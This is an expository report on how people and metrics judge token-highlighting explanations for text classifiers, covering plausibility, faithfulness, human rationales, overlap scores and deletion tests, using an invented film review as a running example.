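# Human ratings of token-highlighting explanations for text classifiers

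## Token highlights and the questions put to raters

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or hateful and ordinary posts. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from those numbers about why a text received its label. A common remedy is to highlight a few words in the text that supposedly drove the prediction. Researchers then ask people whether the highlighted words reasonably justify the label and whether they include everything important.

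The running example is an invented film review: "Seen at the Odeon. The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful and I left happy." A classifier labels it positive with probability 0.94. Highlight A marks "wonderful" and "happy". Highlight B marks "Odeon", a cinema mentioned mostly in positive reviews in the training data.

Explanations similar to highlight B also occur with real data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on texts not used in training. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were labelled atheism. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a good reason for it, is called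 a shortcut.

### From a text to label probabilities

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and combines these, usually through many layers of computation, into a representation of the whole text. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used networks of this type to classify sentences from film reviews. The last step produces one score z for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

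p(label) = exp(z of that label) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. A probability of 0.94 for positive means the positive score is about 2.75 higher than the negative one. This output does not show which tokens produced that difference.

### Attribution scores

An explanation method tries to supply the missing information by giving each token an attribution score, a number for how much it contributes to the output. The simplest way is to delete a token, run the classifier again and record how far the probability falls. Li and colleagues did this with words, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct label. A score can be negative, meaning that the probability rises when the token is deleted. One of their test sentences, "flat, but with a revelatory performance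 by michelle williams", is labelled negative, and their most accurate network did better on it after they deleted "revelatory". In the Odeon review, "thin" is the token most likely to have a negative score. If deleting it raised the probability of positive from 0.94 to 0.97, its score, measured as the fall in probability, would be −0.03.

Gradient methods keep every token and calculate how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent a token change very slightly. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, includes the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input values, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input.

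LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, builds a local surrogate: a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text. It generates many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model g to the resulting probabilities by minimising

sum over copies z of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, and the weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The linear model may use at most K words, and its coefficients serve as the attribution scores.

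Token scores can also come from attention weights, which govern how much each token's representation draws on the others. This takes less computation, because many networks already compute the weights. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, used them directly as token scores in their hate speech classifiers. But DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, point out that the weights apply to internal representations that have already mixed in information from other words. A large weight at the position of "wonderful" therefore need not mean that the word itself mattered.

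These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, applied six of them to one natural language inference model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LIME and a version of SHAP that also alters the input picked out similar tokens. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input agreed least with the rest. Highlights A and B could therefore both come from standard methods applied to the same classifier and review.

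Some systems need no scores. DeYoung and colleagues describe designs in which one network selects part of the text and a second network makes the prediction from that part alone, so the selected text is the highlight.

### From scores to a highlight

A highlight is a set of marked tokens, so making one from token scores requires a cutoff. The usual rule is to mark the k highest-scoring tokens. Another is to mark every token that scores above a threshold.

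Suppose a method gives "wonderful" a score of 0.31, "happy" 0.30, "Odeon" 0.29 and "acting" 0.05, with all other tokens near zero. (These numbers are made up, and a method's scores can misrepresent the classifier.) With k = 2, the rater sees highlight A. With k = 3, or with a threshold of 0.1, "Odeon" is also highlighted, and a rater who would have called A entirely sensible now has to explain why the name of a cinema is included. With k = 4, "acting" is highlighted too, although its score is only about a sixth of that of "Odeon". The classifier and the explanation method are the same in every case.

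Researchers have set k in very different ways. Among the earlier studies that Kamp and colleagues list, one used a k of 6, another used 1 and 2, a third used 5 or 10, and a fourth used 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average number of tokens that people had marked as evidence. A fixed threshold treats long and short texts differently, because scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences.

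Kamp and colleagues proposed letting the scores determine k by marking each token whose score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and above the sentence average. This rule marked an average of 4.5 tokens for the SHAP variant and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators had marked about 4. With a fixed k, LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient tended to agree best with human markings, but this advantage disappeared under the new rule. Comparing two explanation methods by showing raters the top three tokens from each therefore partly tests which method suits k = 3.

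According to *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), setting k too low leaves out important tokens, while setting it too high includes unimportant ones and artificially raises the agreement between methods.

### Human rationales

A human rationale is the set of tokens that a person marks as the evidence for a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced the idea in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They wanted to train classifiers on fewer examples and were not evaluating explanations. They reasoned that someone who reads a film review to label it has already found the reasons for the label, and could highlight them with little extra effort.

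Their guidelines told annotators to mark the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it if the review was negative. The guidelines added, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." One of the three authors marked 1,800 reviews, averaging about 8.5 phrases per review. When four people marked a smaller set, their averages ranged from 5.0 to 11.4 phrases, so the amount marked depended a good deal on the annotator.

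Zaidan and colleagues then removed the marked phrases from copies of the reviews and trained their classifier to be less confident about these copies than about the originals. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Researchers later began using human rationales to evaluate explanations. DeYoung and colleagues assembled seven datasets with human rationales, including the film reviews, and measured how much various models' highlights overlapped with the human markings. The original film annotators had been allowed to stop early, so DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller markings for part of that data.

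Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) note in *Teach Me to Explain* that the wording of instructions affects what people mark. They found that some dataset builders had asked for words "supporting" a label, others for words "determining" it, and others for words that were essential, useful or relevant. Human labels already serve as the standard for a classifier's answers, but giving human rationales the same standing is risky because the human marking is sometimes at fault, as in some of the examples in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020).

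Many papers also use "rationale" for a model's output. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight", following Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's argument that "rationale" implies a human-like intent that a model may not have.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A highlight can be good in two ways, by being plausible or by being faithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Most researchers now use this distinction as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) formulated it.

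They think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also hold that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility.

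Most readers of the Odeon review would find highlight A plausible and highlight B odd. Whether either is faithful depends on what the classifier computed, which readers cannot learn from the review.

The definitions are still in use, but researchers often measure plausibility indirectly. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, defines it as alignment with human intuition and then lists scores for overlap with human rationales. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes agreement with human highlights as a common proxy for plausibility. However, a highlight can fit human intuition and still lose points for incomplete overlap. Suppose an annotator marks "acting is wonderful" and "happy" in the Odeon review, four tokens in all. Both tokens of highlight A are among them, so its precision is 1, but it has only two of the four, so its recall is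 0.5. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.67. Highlight B scores 0. A person judging highlight A directly might well find nothing wrong with it, and would not take a third off its score because "acting" and "is" are missing.

### The basic study

Asking people directly avoids that problem. The rater sees a text, the classifier's predicted label and a highlight, then answers one or more questions about the highlight. The answer is often a Likert rating, a score on a short ordered scale such as 1 to 5.

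Muscato and colleagues ran a study with five raters and forty social media posts. The raters saw each post with the highlighted tokens in bold, along with the predicted label. For the plausibility item, the researchers asked "Do the highlighted spans make sense from a human perspective?" and then whether the rater would choose similar words to justify the given label. A score of 1 meant that the highlights were completely irrelevant, and a score of 5 meant that they closely matched what a person would select. The researchers deliberately included posts with wrong labels and posts with poor highlights.

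Such a study should include wrong labels because the highlight is supposed to justify the label shown, whether or not it is correct. If the classifier had labeled the Odeon review negative and a highlight had marked "thin", a rater could disagree with the label and still accept "thin" as the best available evidence for it.

Raters in *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) scored highlights for 100 film reviews from 1 to 5, separately for usefulness and completeness. The completeness item read "Do you think the selected rationales are enough for explaining the predicted labels?" A score of 3 meant that about as many important tokens were left out as tokens were selected, and a score of 1 meant that the highlight contained no important tokens. The best of the three methods averaged 3.90 for usefulness and 3.88 for completeness, and the weakest averaged 3.69 and 3.53. This report uses "coverage"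 to mean a rater's judgement of whether a highlight includes all the important evidence. This distinguishes it from deletion comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the classifier's probability when the highlighted tokens are removed.

Other designs give raters less information. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), three annotators guessed the label from each extracted highlight, then rated their confidence and the highlight's readability. The highlights came from models, human annotators and random selection, with the human and random ones serving as reference points for the model scores. With human highlights for film reviews, annotators identified the right label 99% of the time.

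For the Odeon review, a basic study would show a rater the text with highlight A marked, along with the label "positive". The rater would score how reasonable the marked words are as a justification for the label, and then how completely they cover the important evidence. Raters, perhaps different ones, would answer the same two questions about highlight B. The study could also show A and B side by side and ask for a pairwise choice of the better highlight for this label, with or without the option of a tie.

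## What it means for a highlight to be reasonable

A rater who calls highlight A of the Odeon review reasonable could mean that the highlighted words, "wonderful" and "happy", support the label positive, that they are the words the rater would have marked, that they convince the rater that positive is the right label, or that they seem to show why the classifier chose it.

Researchers use the word "plausibility" for several standards for a reasonable highlight. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to measure it: comparing the highlight with a human rationale, or asking people whether the highlight makes sense for the predicted label. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, counts similarity to a human expert's choice as part of plausibility. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) instead defines plausibility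 as fit with the user's understanding of the model's inner workings. A highlight can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so a study's result depends on which question its raters thought they were answering.

### What a rater can answer from the page

**Do these words support the label shown?** This is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because the rater can see the text, the label and the highlight. The rater still needs some knowledge of the subject. Any fluent reader can judge "wonderful" in a film review, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms convince a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed.

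**Would you have marked the same words?** Raters can answer this too, but they should mark the text themselves before they see the highlight. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, warn that reviewing an existing explanation might bias a person's perception. A "no" is hard to interpret, since a rater may prefer other words and still find the highlighted ones acceptable. Muscato and colleagues combined this question with the previous one in a single plausibility item, with one score for both.

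**Does the highlight convince you that the label is right?** Raters can say whether they believe the label, but their answer may have little to do with the highlight. Anyone who reads the whole Odeon review will think it positive, whichever words are in bold. One way to isolate the highlight's effect is to hide the rest of the text and have raters guess the label. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* does this, and treats success at guessing as one part of plausibility and readability as another.

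It is also unclear whether a high score on this question is good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people given an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. If the classifier is wrong, a convincing highlight makes the error harder to notice.

A rater cannot tell by looking at a highlight whether it shows why the model decided as it did. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation.

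The question is also ambiguous, because readers can interpret a highlight in different ways. In the *Aligning* paper, Jacovi and Goldberg list several such interpretations. Readers might think the system chose the words after making its decision, as supporting evidence, or beforehand, as a summary on which to base the decision. They might also think the words include everything that informed the decision. One system might classify the whole Odeon review and then look for supporting words, while another picks out two words and uses only those to classify the review. Both could display "wonderful" and "happy", and a rater would see no difference.

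### Four hard cases

In the first case, described earlier, the classifier wrongly labels the Odeon review negative and the highlight marks "thin". A rater can accept the word as evidence for the label and might well have marked it themselves, but it will not convince many people that the review is negative. Whether the word caused the error is unknown.

Raters find it hard to judge a highlight separately from the answer it accompanies. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied question answering rather than classification. They had 40 people produce explanations, some by highlighting the source text and some in writing. They then showed human and machine explanations to 136 other participants, alongside answers, half of them wrong. Participants found explanations of correct answers more helpful and of higher quality than explanations of wrong ones.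 For correct answers, they also rated human highlights above those from integrated gradients. Across correct and wrong answers together, the conditions did not differ in overall satisfaction with the explanations or trust in the system.

The same study shows why approval is a poor measure of usefulness. Participants who trusted the system more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to do worse at the task. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the participants who saw them had the highest task scores. The differences in task scores between groups were not statistically significant. Pafla and colleagues note that distrust is useful when a system is wrong half the time, so the negative relationship might be weaker with a more accurate system.

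The second case is a correct prediction with irrelevant highlights. The label is positive, and the highlight marks "Seen" and "plot", which do not support the label and which hardly anyone would have marked. The explanation may still be faithful, because a classifier can reach the right answer in ways a person would not. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, demonstrated this with a reading comprehension model that chose among candidate answers to a question about a passage. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer 64% of the time. Among the questions it had answered correctly, the figure was 68%. For most of the unchanged answers, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A faithful highlight for this model might well leave the question unmarked, which would look absurd to a person.

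Highlight B is the third case, a shortcut. Raters will reject "Odeon" as support for a positive label. But if the classifier learned to associate the cinema with praise, highlight B is the more informative highlight, and its low rating reflects a flaw in the classifier. Every rater could give "seen" and "Odeon" the same score, even if "seen" is a mistake by the explanation method and "Odeon" correctly shows what a bad classifier learned.

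A highlight that looks sensible can also hide a shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example in which a two-part system wrongly labels this review negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The first part has learned from human rationales which words to select, and the second part classifies from the selected words. The word "Iran" tips the system towards negative, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. But people rarely give such a reason, so the first part selects "disappointed" instead. Raters would agree that "disappointed" supports a negative label and would have no way to discover the role of "Iran".

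In the last case the highlight marks only the two full stops in the Odeon review. A rater will reject it at once as support for any label, but punctuation can carry information about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg took existing two-part systems and tried to predict their decisions from the positions of the highlighted tokens alone. On film review sentences, their predictions were right between 52% and 63% of the time for three systems, compared with 50% for guessing. Counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features in the highlighted text also predicted the decisions better than the same counts in the full text. This does not prove that the systems used such signals, but nothing in their design prevents it.

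Highlighted punctuation can even be useful without explaining anything. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

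### Overlap as a substitute for asking

Many studies report a highlight's overlap with human rationales as its plausibility, without asking anyone to rate the highlight. Overlap measures only whether a person marked the same words.

Mohseni and Ragan point out that a direct rating applies only to the highlight the rater saw, so every new explanation method requires new ratings, whereas a collection of human rationales works for any number of methods. To collect rationales, they had two electrical engineers and two physicians read messages on electronics and medicine and mark the words a reader would need to recognise the main topic. They also describe an intermediate option in which people remove wrong words from a machine's highlight and add missing ones. The amount of editing measures the highlight's quality.

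There are two common overlap measures. Let H be the set of highlighted tokens and R the set in the human rationale. Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either:

IoU = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

Token F1, already worked out for highlight A, combines precision (the share of H that is in R) with recall (the share of R that is in H):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

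For a single text, F1 equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank highlights in the same order. DeYoung and colleagues instead use IoU to compare spans, which are unbroken runs of tokens. They count a highlighted span as a match if its IoU with some human span is above 0.5, then compute an F1 score from the number of matches.

The human rationale is again the invented one, "acting is wonderful" and "happy", with each word counted as one token. Besides highlights A and B, the table includes two new ones. C marks "I left happy", and D marks "acting is".

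| Highlight | Tokens shared with the human rationale | Token IoU | Token F1 | Span-match F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "wonderful", "happy" | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B: "Odeon" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: "I left happy" | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0 |
| D: "acting is" | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Highlight C is unusual but acceptable. Someone who left the cinema happy presumably liked the film, and many raters would accept it as support for a positive label. It scores 0.29 on token F1 and zero on span matching, because "I left happy" is three times as long as the human span "happy". A reader can't tell from highlight D whether the acting was good or bad, yet D ties with A on the token measures and scores higher on span matching.

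Part of the problem is relying on only one human rationale. If a second annotator had marked "I left happy", highlight C would score 1 against that rationale. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single reference turns one valid explanation into the standard for all others, and that evaluations of ambiguous or subjective tasks should allow for several. More references would raise C's score but would not lower D's, because the measures count shared words regardless of which ones carry the meaning.

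Overlap scores are also misleading when the classifier predicts the wrong label. Dataset builders usually give annotators the correct label and ask them to mark the evidence for it, so the human rationale for the Odeon review contains evidence that it is positive. If the classifier mistakenly labels the review negative, a highlight of "thin" scores 0, even though it supports the label shown. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) let annotators choose the label and then mark the evidence for their choice. With enough annotators, this could produce some rationales for labels that the dataset counts as wrong. For a review as clearly positive as the Odeon one, a researcher would probably have to ask annotators directly for evidence for the negative label.

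Direct ratings and overlap are partly linked in practice. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people may judge a highlight by comparing it with their own sense of which words matter. If so, some raters who are asked whether the words support the label are instead reporting whether they would have marked those words themselves. Researchers can discourage this by stating in the instructions that different words could be equally acceptable.

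### How instructions to annotators change the ranking

An overlap score also depends on what the annotators thought they had to mark. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested this by giving annotators different instructions for the same texts. They chose 100 short film review sentences with clear sentiment, and three crowd workers marked each one under each of seven instructions. The workers always saw the correct label, and the researchers had screened them for careful work.

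Four instructions were vague and asked workers to mark either "words" or "parts" of the review that either "support" the sentiment or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more also asked for parts that support the sentiment, but added example markings, short in one version and long in the other. The seventh was more precise and asked workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the sentiment.

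Chiang and Lee then applied five explanation methods to a classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018. For each sentence, they highlighted as many words as the three workers had marked on average. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of marks are identical and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. They compared the highlights with each worker's marks and kept the highest kappa for each sentence. The table shows the results for the three gradient methods, with the instructions ordered by how much the workers marked. Smooth gradient averages the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the input.

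| Instruction | Share of words marked | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Smooth gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Parts that support | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Words that support | 36% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Parts that support, short examples | 36% | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
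| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Parts that support, long examples | 45% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Integrated gradients came first under two of the instructions and third under the other five. Its agreement with people fell almost steadily as they marked more words, possibly because it agrees with them about the few most important words and less about the rest. Agreement for the other two methods in the top three hardly changed. LIME and deleting one word at a time took the last two places under every instruction. The deletion method reached only 0.34 even when workers also imagined removing words.

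With 100 sentences, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods are probably too small to interpret. The change from 0.47 to 0.34 for integrated gradients is harder to dismiss. The results did not hold on the study's second dataset, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. Chiang and Lee suspect this was because the classifier performed worse on it. The study therefore does not show which instruction is best, or that integrated gradients always suits short rationales. But when a paper uses overlap to claim that one method is more plausible than another, readers need to know what the annotators were told.

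### Self-explanations, attribution methods and human rationales

Large language models can also produce highlights. A user can ask the model to classify a text and then list the words that justify its answer, which researchers call a self-explanation. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares these lists with human rationales and attribution methods. The latest version covers four fairly small models with public weights: Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Qwen3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

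They used three tasks of increasing difficulty. The first was classifying the sentiment of film review sentences about 20 tokens long, some of them also translated into Danish and Italian. The second was deciding whether a news article, averaging about 945 tokens, contained evidence of a particular sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. The third was checking claims about climate change against five statements retrieved from Wikipedia. All four models were almost perfect on the English film reviews. On the climate claims, which had four possible labels, the best model had an average F1 score of 0.45 across the labels.

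For English film reviews, the self-explanations mostly showed moderate agreement with the human rationales, with kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. Agreement on sentiment was lowest for the translations, at 0.31 for Mistral in Italian, 0.32 for Mistral in Danish and 0.33 for Gemma in Danish. Agreement depended heavily on the length of the text and the difficulty of the task. On the climate statements, the three human annotators agreed with one another at an average kappa of only 0.36, so a model's low score on this task need not mean that its highlights are unreasonable.

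For attribution, Brandl and Eberle used gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the tokens. These methods, by contrast, tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens, which people seldom mark as evidence. Formatting tokens make up 12 to 14% of the texts in the three datasets, so a few would appear in a random highlight too. To begin comparing the selections, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5, summarise the differences between samples of the top 5% of tokens from each source.

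Self-explanations are probably the more reasonable highlights, in the sense that they mark the words a person would mark. A model trained to produce helpful and coherent text can be expected to mark those words whatever led to its answer. Brandl and Eberle also changed the input tokens and found that the self-explanations contained tokens that mattered to the models' predictions. For film reviews and forced labour, however, they asked for a self-explanation only when the model had classified the text correctly. The comparison on those tasks therefore leaves out wrong predictions, where a highlight that people find reasonable can do the most harm.

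## What it means for a highlight to be comprehensive

A highlight can contain only reasonable words and still leave out half the evidence. Researchers call a highlight "comprehensive" if it leaves out nothing important, but they use the word for three different things. Two of these, coverage and deletion comprehensiveness, were introduced earlier. Coverage is a reader's judgement based on what people find in the text, while deletion comprehensiveness is measured on the classifier, so a highlight can do very well on one and badly on the other. The third is a property of some human rationales, whose annotators tried to mark all the evidence and not just enough to justify the label.

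### Coverage as readers judge it

Raters need the full text to judge coverage. Someone who sees only "wonderful" and "happy" can't know whether the review also praises the music or says the ending ruined everything. Even with the full text, raters have to search for evidence that isn't highlighted, which takes more effort than judging the highlighted words.

*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes a rating task that a highlighting study could usefully adapt, although its raters judged answers to questions. Five crowd workers judged each answer with the whole article in front of them. They chose between "complete" and three grades of missing information (minor, major or all), then listed the missing sentences and explained their choice. Other people can check such a list. Raters of highlights could similarly click on the words they think are missing.

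The question must also make clear what counts as evidence. In the Odeon review, "thin" is important but counts against the label positive. A rater asked whether highlight A includes "everything important" could reasonably say no because "thin" is missing. The word is irrelevant if the rater is asked whether the highlight includes all the important evidence for the label shown.

Some labels depend on what a text doesn't contain. A comment is labeled "no attack", for example, because it contains no personal attack, and Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that an absence can't be highlighted. Asking whether a highlight is comprehensive makes little sense for such texts.

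### Human rationales that mark everything

DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark all the evidence in 200 film reviews, which took about five minutes per review. In their validation data, the original markings cover 7.45% of the text and the exhaustive ones cover 19.10%. For medical articles, where the task is to decide whether a treatment changed an outcome, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%, and medical professionals spent an average of 31 minutes on each article. Annotators who may stop early seem to leave out more than half of what others would mark as evidence.

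A partial rationale can be a good justification for a label. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase is enough to justify a negative label, although the second is also evidence. But a partial rationale is a poor standard for judging a highlight that is meant to include all the evidence, because any real evidence outside the rationale counts as an error when the highlight includes it. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend using exhaustive rationales to judge such highlights.

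Researchers can easily misjudge whether a dataset's rationales are exhaustive. DeYoung and colleagues treated the rationales in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as more or less exhaustive, while a later study did not expect them to be. Both papers treated the rationales in e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, as exhaustive. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagreed because the instructions allowed annotators to mark words only in the second sentence when neither sentence implied or contradicted the other. Researchers who want to use human rationales to measure coverage should therefore read the original instructions rather than a summary.

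### Deleting the highlight

DeYoung and colleagues defined two measurements that need no human judgement. Let x be the text, r the highlighted tokens, and x \ r the text without them. Let m be the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicted from the full text. Then

deletion comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A large deletion comprehensiveness value means that the prediction depended on the highlighted tokens, while a small sufficiency value means that those tokens alone produce roughly the same probability as the full text. Either value can be negative. Negative deletion comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident when the highlighted tokens were removed.

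The table applies both formulas to the Odeon review, with invented probabilities.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of positive | Fall from 0.94 | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlight A ("wonderful", "happy") | 0.90 | 0.04 | Deletion comprehensiveness of A |
| Without highlight B ("Odeon") | 0.35 | 0.59 | Deletion comprehensiveness of B |
| Only highlight A | 0.43 | 0.51 | Sufficiency of A |
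| Only highlight B | 0.93 | 0.01 | Sufficiency of B |

Most readers would say that A covers the evidence and B misses it. Both measurements favour B, which suggests that this classifier relies mainly on the name of the cinema. (If so, the attribution scores invented earlier, which put "wonderful" and "happy" just ahead of "Odeon", misrepresent it.)

Falls in probability can be misleading because softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1. The difference between the two labels' scores is about 2.75 for the full review. Deleting A lowers the probability to 0.90 and the score difference to 2.20, a fall of 0.55. Deleting B lowers them to 0.35 and −0.62, a fall of 3.37 in the score difference. B therefore matters about six times as much as A when measured by score difference, but about fifteen times as much when measured by probability.

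The result also depends on how researchers remove a token. Some cut it out, and others replace it with a special mask token. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) replaces it with a padding token, a blank that normally fills up short texts. Each method produces a text unlike those in the training data, such as "Seen at the. The plot is thin", and this mismatch may cause some of the change in probability. One alternative is to remove the tokens from the training data and retrain the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) leaves retraining out of its formal account of token-removal tests, which covers only a fixed model's responses to different inputs.

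### Why coverage needs a second question

Highlighting the whole text guarantees full coverage. In the Odeon review, this would mark all 17 words. A rater looking for missing evidence would find none, and recall against the earlier four-word human rationale ("acting is wonderful" and "happy") would be 1. Precision would be only 4/17, or about 0.24.

The measurements on the classifier have the same weakness. Suppose the classifier assigns the positive class a probability of 0.30 for an empty text. Highlighting the whole text then gives a deletion comprehensiveness of 0.64, higher than highlight B's, and a sufficiency of 0, the value for an unchanged prediction.

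A coverage question therefore needs a second question alongside it, such as "Does the highlight include words that are not evidence for this label?" A rater's answer to the first estimates recall, and the answer to the second estimates precision. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) has a similar pair among its criteria for free-text explanations: whether the explanation includes all the necessary steps or evidence, and whether it is as short as possible without losing information.

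The other solution is to give every method the same number of tokens. A method can then improve its coverage only by choosing better tokens. But texts differ in how much evidence they contain, so a fixed length will be too short for some and too long for others. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) set a separate length for each text, with the usual fixed length as the upper limit. For one version of LIME on one reading comprehension dataset, the highlights averaged about 20 tokens shorter than the limit, and the vast majority of texts did not need the full length.

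A fixed length is good enough for comparing two methods on the same texts, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret on their own, because a low coverage rating may only show that the limit was too tight. With k = 2, no highlight of the Odeon review could include all four words of the human rationale.

### Human rationales can fail the deletion tests

If the deletion tests measured what people mean by complete evidence, human rationales should score well on them. Samuel Carton, Anirudh Rathore and Chenhao Tan tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets and four types of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Deleting the human rationale lowered the probability RoBERTa gave its prediction by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. RoBERTa was generally the most accurate classifier, but sufficiency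 was worse for it than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets, so the same human rationale can score worse with a more accurate classifier.

Highlights can fail for several reasons. In one abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one insult but missed another, so deleting the marked insult lowered the probability by only 0.001. In another case, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying" to show that two sentences about a man on a couch contradict each other. Any reader would accept these words as enough, but the classifier assigned the right label almost no probability when given them alone.

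A classifier's bias can also distort the results. The classifier for Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so for a harmless comment, an empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient and had a deletion comprehensiveness of zero. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each result with the fall for an empty text. In the Odeon example that fall is 0.64, so deletion comprehensiveness becomes 0.04/0.64 = 0.06 for A and 0.59/0.64 = 0.92 for B. After this correction, the apparent difference between supported and refuted claims in the fact-checking data largely disappeared. The corrected scores still changed considerably during training, even after accuracy had levelled off, so they depend on the particular version of the classifier as well as on the rationale.

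The probability can also fall when no evidence is missing. On the reading comprehension dataset, keeping only the human rationale lowered RoBERTa's probability for its original prediction by about 0.15 on average but raised its accuracy. This apparently removed distracting text and kept the evidence needed for a correct prediction.

Carton and colleagues also looked for superfluous words in the human rationales. They dropped a growing share of the marked tokens at random and repeated both tests. If the remaining tokens still suffice after many are dropped, the rationale contained more than the classifier needed. The extra tokens could be irrelevant or repeated evidence. Deletion comprehensiveness helps distinguish the two, because dropped tokens go back into the classifier's input. If those tokens can support the prediction by themselves, deletion comprehensiveness falls quickly. For the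 film reviews, sufficiency worsened slowly and deletion comprehensiveness fell fairly fast, so the extra tokens were mostly repeated evidence, as reviewers who like a film tend to say so several times.

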